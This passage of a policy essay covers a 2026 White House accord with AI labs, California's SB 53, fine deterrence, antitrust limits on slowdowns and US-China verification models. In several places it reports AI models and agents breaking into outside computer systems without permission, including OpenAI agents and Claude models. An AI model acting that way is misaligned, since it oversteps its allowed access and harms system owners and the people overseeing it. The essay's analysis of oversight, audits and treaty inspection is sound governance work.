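Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's SI Force and agreed to the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

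| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| **An internal team** that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
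| **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| **An independent board committee** that receives the reports and oversees repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The internal team's powers matter more than they might seem to. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI evidently had people who could see the problem but could not make the company act. The accord requires companies to "empower" their internal teams, and a team that executives can overrule without telling anyone would hardly meet that requirement.

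The auditor checks only whether the controls operate "as intended", so weak ones can pass, as they can under Illinois's audits.

The accord carries no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission matters because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a company that advertises a safety promise it doesn't keep may be doing that.

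The signatories could give the accord legal force themselves by copying its commitments into the frameworks they publish under SB 53. California could then fine them for not following through. A company that means to keep the commitments would take on little extra risk.

The accord has some merits. The companies agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing, much faster than any legislature has worked. The Cato Institute, which is usually wary of regulation, considered the framework a positive step in many ways, although Londono (2026) added in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The administration also has informal power over the signatories, as it showed with Fable 5, but officials may not care whether the companies comply. David Sacks treated the signing as proof that companies were already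 "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

The December dates at least make it possible to check the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings, which is weaker than its wording on the auditors. If a company has not named an auditor by early January, it has either missed the deadline or kept the auditor's identity secret, and secrecy would make the audit less useful to everyone else.

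### The first tests of the laws

Private groups made the first public attempts to hold a company to SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework. A company can therefore get some protection from writing its framework ambiguously, unless a court interprets unclear promises against it.

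The attack on Hugging Face led to a class action against OpenAI in a San Francisco court. According to Duball, the plaintiffs base their main claim on California's computer-crime law, and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. They can't base that claim on SB 53 because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it. If they win, the case could deter companies more than SB 53's fines do, because the $1 million limit on those fines doesn't apply to damages.

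The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December, too short a time to judge how it will use them. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger.

Regulators also have to avoid punishing companies for reporting incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. If every such report led to a large fine, companies would look less hard for incidents and argue more about which ones counted. The Code of Practice deals with this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It makes sense to set a much higher penalty for hiding an incident than for having one.

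### What a fine has to outweigh

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the expected cost is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. The expected cost is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and has a new model that needs another month of tests under its framework. Releasing the model now would add $200 million in profit from new customers. The company compares that gain with a possible fine of either a fixed $1 million or 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million.

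| Chance of paying | Expected cost of the fixed fine | Expected cost of the 3% fine |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | $100,000 | $60 million |
| **One in three** | $333,000 | $200 million |
| **100%** | $1 million | $600 million |

The fixed fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay, because it would still keep 99.5% of the gain. California's limit applies to each violation, but the state would have to prove 200 violations to cancel out the profit. The fine of 3% of revenue deters the company once the chance of paying exceeds one in three. If the chance is 10%, the fine would have to be 10% of revenue.

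Better detection is therefore as valuable as a bigger fine. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers make a given penalty a stronger deterrent, which reduces the need to threaten companies with ruinous fines.

A fine set as a share of revenue can also be too small to deter a violation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If an early release raised a valuation like that by 0.1%, shareholders would gain $1.4 billion, more than twice the larger fine. A company that keeps its best model for internal research may also have little revenue on which to base a fine.

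The power to suspend a model avoids some of these problems. If a month's head start is worth $200 million, three months off the market might cost the company about $600 million, and the penalty grows with the value of the model. Unlike a fine, suspension also removes the danger. But customers who did nothing wrong lose a service they rely on, so officials may hesitate to suspend a popular model.

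Companies have reasons besides fines to obey a safety law. Banks and hospitals might leave a supplier that had broken one, and some researchers would refuse to work for it. These reasons probably explain much of the compliance so far, but they are weakest for a company with few such customers.

### Why a company may want a law but not go first

Anthropic's calls for limits on the speed of AI development are consistent with its building stronger models as fast as it can. Its critics see hypocrisy in doing both, and there may be some.

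In a hypothetical example, two companies can each release a model now or wait a month. Waiting costs a company $50 million in delayed sales. If only one waits, it also loses $200 million of business to the other. Each company that waits reduces the chance of a disaster, which is worth $50 million to itself and $50 million to the other. The table shows the first company's gain or loss for each combination of choices.

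| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | Gains $50 million | Loses $200 million |
| **Company releases now** | Gains $250 million | Neither gains nor loses |

The company does better by releasing now, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release, although each would be $50 million better off if both waited. A law that makes both wait gives them this better outcome, which neither can get alone.

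This reasoning excuses less than companies sometimes suggest. It doesn't apply to precautions that are easy to take, such as letting in evaluators, and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period suggests that a leading company can manage a short delay. Amodei thinks a company's good example has more influence when the company is ahead, but he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that says it is waiting for a law should also be judged by the laws it promotes, and Anthropic did poorly by that standard with its draft bill of October.

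The companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

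The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Their claim looks weak because executives who separately say that AI should slow down have not necessarily made one, and their companies have so far kept releasing models quickly. An actual agreement to slow down would be much more vulnerable to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because price competition led to unsafe buildings. Rivals who agreed to delay their models would probably have to make a similar argument. Under the White House accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set safety standards, but government encouragement does not by itself protect such meetings from antitrust law.

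Companies face much less legal risk when they jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint lobbying.

Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safe for companies to share test methods and warn each other about incidents. It would be less useful for a slowdown, because companies would have to discuss training plans and release dates, the subjects competition authorities least want rivals to discuss.

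## Whether one country can impose conditions while its rivals do not

An American law can make every American company wait, so that none has to release early for fear of the others, but it can't do the same to Chinese companies. Many opponents therefore expect strict conditions to let a less careful rival overtake the United States.

This race argument needs four premises:

1. The conditions would slow American companies appreciably.
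2. Chinese companies would carry on at their present speed.
3. The American lead is too short to absorb the difference.
4. The world would be worse off if China got there first, because its companies would be less careful or because of what its government would do with the technology.

If all four are true, conditions are safe only if China adopts them too, or if they delay American companies by less than their lead over China. President Trump seems to accept the argument. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 on an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson deny that the two countries are in a race, or that it would be worth running. Most supporters of conditions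 accept more of the argument than that and dispute individual premises.

### How long the lead is

The first premise is true of some conditions but not others. Publishing a safety framework causes almost no delay. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day one by about four months, while a halt could last decades.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A 14-day wait fits easily within that lead, but a 60-day wait would use up all of it at the low end if China did not slow down as well.

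These figures are judgements, and other estimates differ. An older forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, put China three to six months behind even though it estimated that the United States had five times as much computing power. American chips are divided among many companies, so China could narrow the gap by concentrating its own in one project. Anthropic also describes a substantial American lead in compute but a much smaller one in models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, and hopes in the meantime to keep its models within a year or two of the American ones by smuggling chips and stealing advances.

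Anyone can download an open-weight model, and in early December the leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* It scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%. China may be able to do more than its open models show, since Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights.

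### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer

A country that is six months behind might take a year to catch up with a rival that has stopped. According to Gan, this is because a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which includes learning from published work, copying and theft. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy.

Suppose China is 100 units behind when American companies halt. Each month its own research gains 3.4 units and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap. At first it gains 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months. But once the gap is down to 50 units it gains only 10 a month, and near the end little more than the 3.4 from its own research. The whole journey takes 12 months. In the simple version of Gan's model, the catch-up time is

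T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Here δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9.

The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan infers the share from the two guesses about the lead. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

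### Whether China would carry on at the same speed

If diffusion matters even half that much, the second premise is doubtful. The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would find less worth stealing and would have weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation).

The United States can also lengthen its lead directly. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, raises it to 13.3 months. Gan leaves out the cost of either policy. IFP recommends both kinds of policy, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, help for companies against distillation, and security guidelines for model weights. So anyone who accepts the race argument has good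 reason to support at least one strict condition, a duty to protect models from theft.

### Whether China would be less careful

China already has something like a licence for public AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules are largely about political content, and they exempt models not offered to the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore automate its AI research internally without complying with them.

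Chinese companies have mostly addressed catastrophic risks with voluntary promises that outsiders can't check. Some take precautions. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. Moonshot then published the weights, so it can no longer withdraw the model.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would not limit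 how powerful a model a Chinese company may build at home.

Trump's and Xi's public statements don't suggest that China is the more reckless country. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence of what either government will do, but a Chinese official could cite Trump's to argue against restricting AI in China while the United States races ahead.

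The other half of the fourth premise is about power. Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because it thinks the party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. That worry would remain however careful Chinese developers were. But it matters less to someone who mainly fears loss of control, since a system nobody controls is about as dangerous whichever country built it.

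### What one country can achieve alone

Gan also calculates what happens if the leader adopts various rules while the follower races. He uses the scenario from his work on risk ceilings, in which the leader alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. The results depend on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can then defend everyone against the other's AI, or continues until both finish.

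| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first finisher ends the danger | Chance if both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Races at full speed** | 80% | 99% |
| **Pauses for 12 months and does safety research** | 29% | 94% |
| **Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety** | 41% | 86% |
| **Lets only older models do research** | 87% | 97% |
| **Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling** | 97% | 99% |
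| **Pauses for 24 months together with the follower** | 7% | 79% |

The leader stays ahead in every row, so losing the lead doesn't explain why some rules do worse than others. The lag on research models and the risk ceiling do badly because they slow the leader late, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. Both rules look helpful if one ignores the follower, because they reduce the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively.

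The second column provides the better argument for an agreement. If American success would not stop a Chinese catastrophe, even a well-designed American rule removes little of the risk. The percentages come from a pessimistic scenario in which the follower does safety research at only half the leader's rate. Still, a legislator who wants the United States to act alone should have some idea of how the country would protect itself from a rival that finishes later.

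### When an agreement would hold

Gan then asks when two countries would voluntarily keep to a joint pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances without being caught, it gets 3.2 and the country that paused gets 0.6. Both are therefore better off pausing together than racing, but each is tempted to cheat.

Inspections deter cheating if they catch it often enough and early enough. When one country catches the other, it restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond before a cheating follower draws level. A 32% chance of detection in that time is enough to deter the follower. Its average payoff from cheating would be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by complying. If it cheated anyway, it would still succeed about two times in three.

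In Gan's example, joint pausing is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up with the frozen frontier sooner. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries doesn't change. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months and inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

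| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Inspections cost half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Inspections cost twice as much** | Never |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months instead of six** | 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research and verify it** | 25.5 |
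| **The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind** | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and held them fixed throughout a planned 36-month pause. He also assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, and that being overtaken at the frozen frontier means losing. But in the same scenario, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out the pause would still reach the final milestone first. If he uses the scenario's catastrophe risks instead of milder ones, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower knows this.

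The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking response time is a more robust finding. It means that a treaty that stopped training but let both sides keep adding chips would become harder to enforce every month, so the treaty should probably limit new chips as well.

Export controls have mixed effects on such a treaty. They keep the rivals unequal, which gives the leader more time to respond. But if the leader would also win more of the power in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating. If the leader's share is 55% instead of half, the last month moves forward from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

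### What inspectors would have to see

A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, even the first is difficult. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040, both countries would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Research would also be open to inspection.

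| What inspectors check | Possible methods | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | A registry with a unique ID for each chip, records of every transfer, random audits | Smuggled chips, or output from an undeclared factory |
| **Data centres** | Declarations, site visits, intelligence gathering | Small or scattered sites |
| **Training runs** | Usage reports, coded challenges to chips, tamper-resistant features on the chip | Training disguised as service to customers |
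| **Research** | Access to records and staff | Better algorithms developed with few chips |

Belfield proposed most of the methods for chips and training. He estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. A run that large would be hard to hide, but a cheat might not need one. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7% of the leader's compute, because most of its early progress comes from diffusion. Inspectors who looked only for giant data centres could miss such a programme.

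The methods also need development. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would build prototypes and test hardware, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other country's help. Such monitoring is useful even without a treaty. It also partly avoids an old problem in arms control. As the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in 2020, the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a country's security. For example, an inspector who can see what a data centre is computing may also learn the country's military secrets.

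### Agencies, triggers and hotlines

Belfield's proposal is modelled on the nuclear system. An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each country's regulation met common standards and would also spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries that failed the check from importing advanced chips. The threat of losing those imports would give the agency more leverage than most international bodies have, but less over China than over any other country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Until they catch up,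 an offer of chips might still persuade China to comply, if Washington were willing to make it.

A treaty could instead be an if-then commitment, taking effect only at an agreed danger sign such as the full automation of AI research. Governments that disagree about the risk might still sign it. However, each country would have to let others look for the sign inside its companies, and the leading country would have a reason to deny that the sign had appeared. The inspection system would also have to exist beforehand, because neither side could build it in the few months that the lead allows. IFP suggests using the talks with China to prepare verification and write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability, which would be a sensible start whether or not a treaty followed.

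So far the United States and China have agreed to much less. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue also covers methods of testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that it includes no commitment to slow development.

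A hotline is still worth having. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is easy to imagine after a summer in which American models broke into outside computer systems without permission. The expert calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow ones, such as joint exercises and exchanges on testing.

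The record supports her caution. In 2024 the Americans sent technical experts to talks in Geneva, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi extended this to military decisions that involve AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

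Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so the compact could give a say to countries that a two-power treaty would leave out. But a compact on those topics would be closer to a disclosure law than to a licence or a speed limit, and it would not resolve the fear of rivals racing ahead unless each country could check that the others were complying.

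### Acting alone or waiting

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. Waiting for them has little downside for Britain, because few frontier developers are based there. If the United States waited, the companies building the riskiest systems would remain under weaker rules for as long as the talks lasted.

People who would rather wait have two good arguments. A country that has already slowed down has less to offer in exchange for a rival's restraint. And if the rival never slows down, the first country may have given up its lead for a small reduction in risk, as the right-hand column of Gan's first set of results suggests.

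The AI Futures Project would meet the second objection by making American limits adjustable. Regulators would set the permitted risk at the level the United States could achieve alone, then lower it if China regulated and raise it if China accelerated. This seems better than a fixed rule, provided the government can tell what Chinese companies are doing. It also gives China something to gain from restraint, which partly answers the argument about bargaining. Amodei similarly wants safety talks with China alongside strict export controls, although Beijing may ask for chips in return for cooperating.

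Whether a country should wait for its rivals before imposing a condition depends on how much the condition would delay its own developers. Audits, incident reports and embedded evaluators cause so little delay that the United States need not wait for China. Security rules protect the American lead. A waiting period of a few weeks is also shorter than most estimates of that lead, but one of many months would put it at risk unless the higher estimates are right and China slows down too. A halt of several years would outlast even the highest estimate, so it would need an agreement that both countries could verify.
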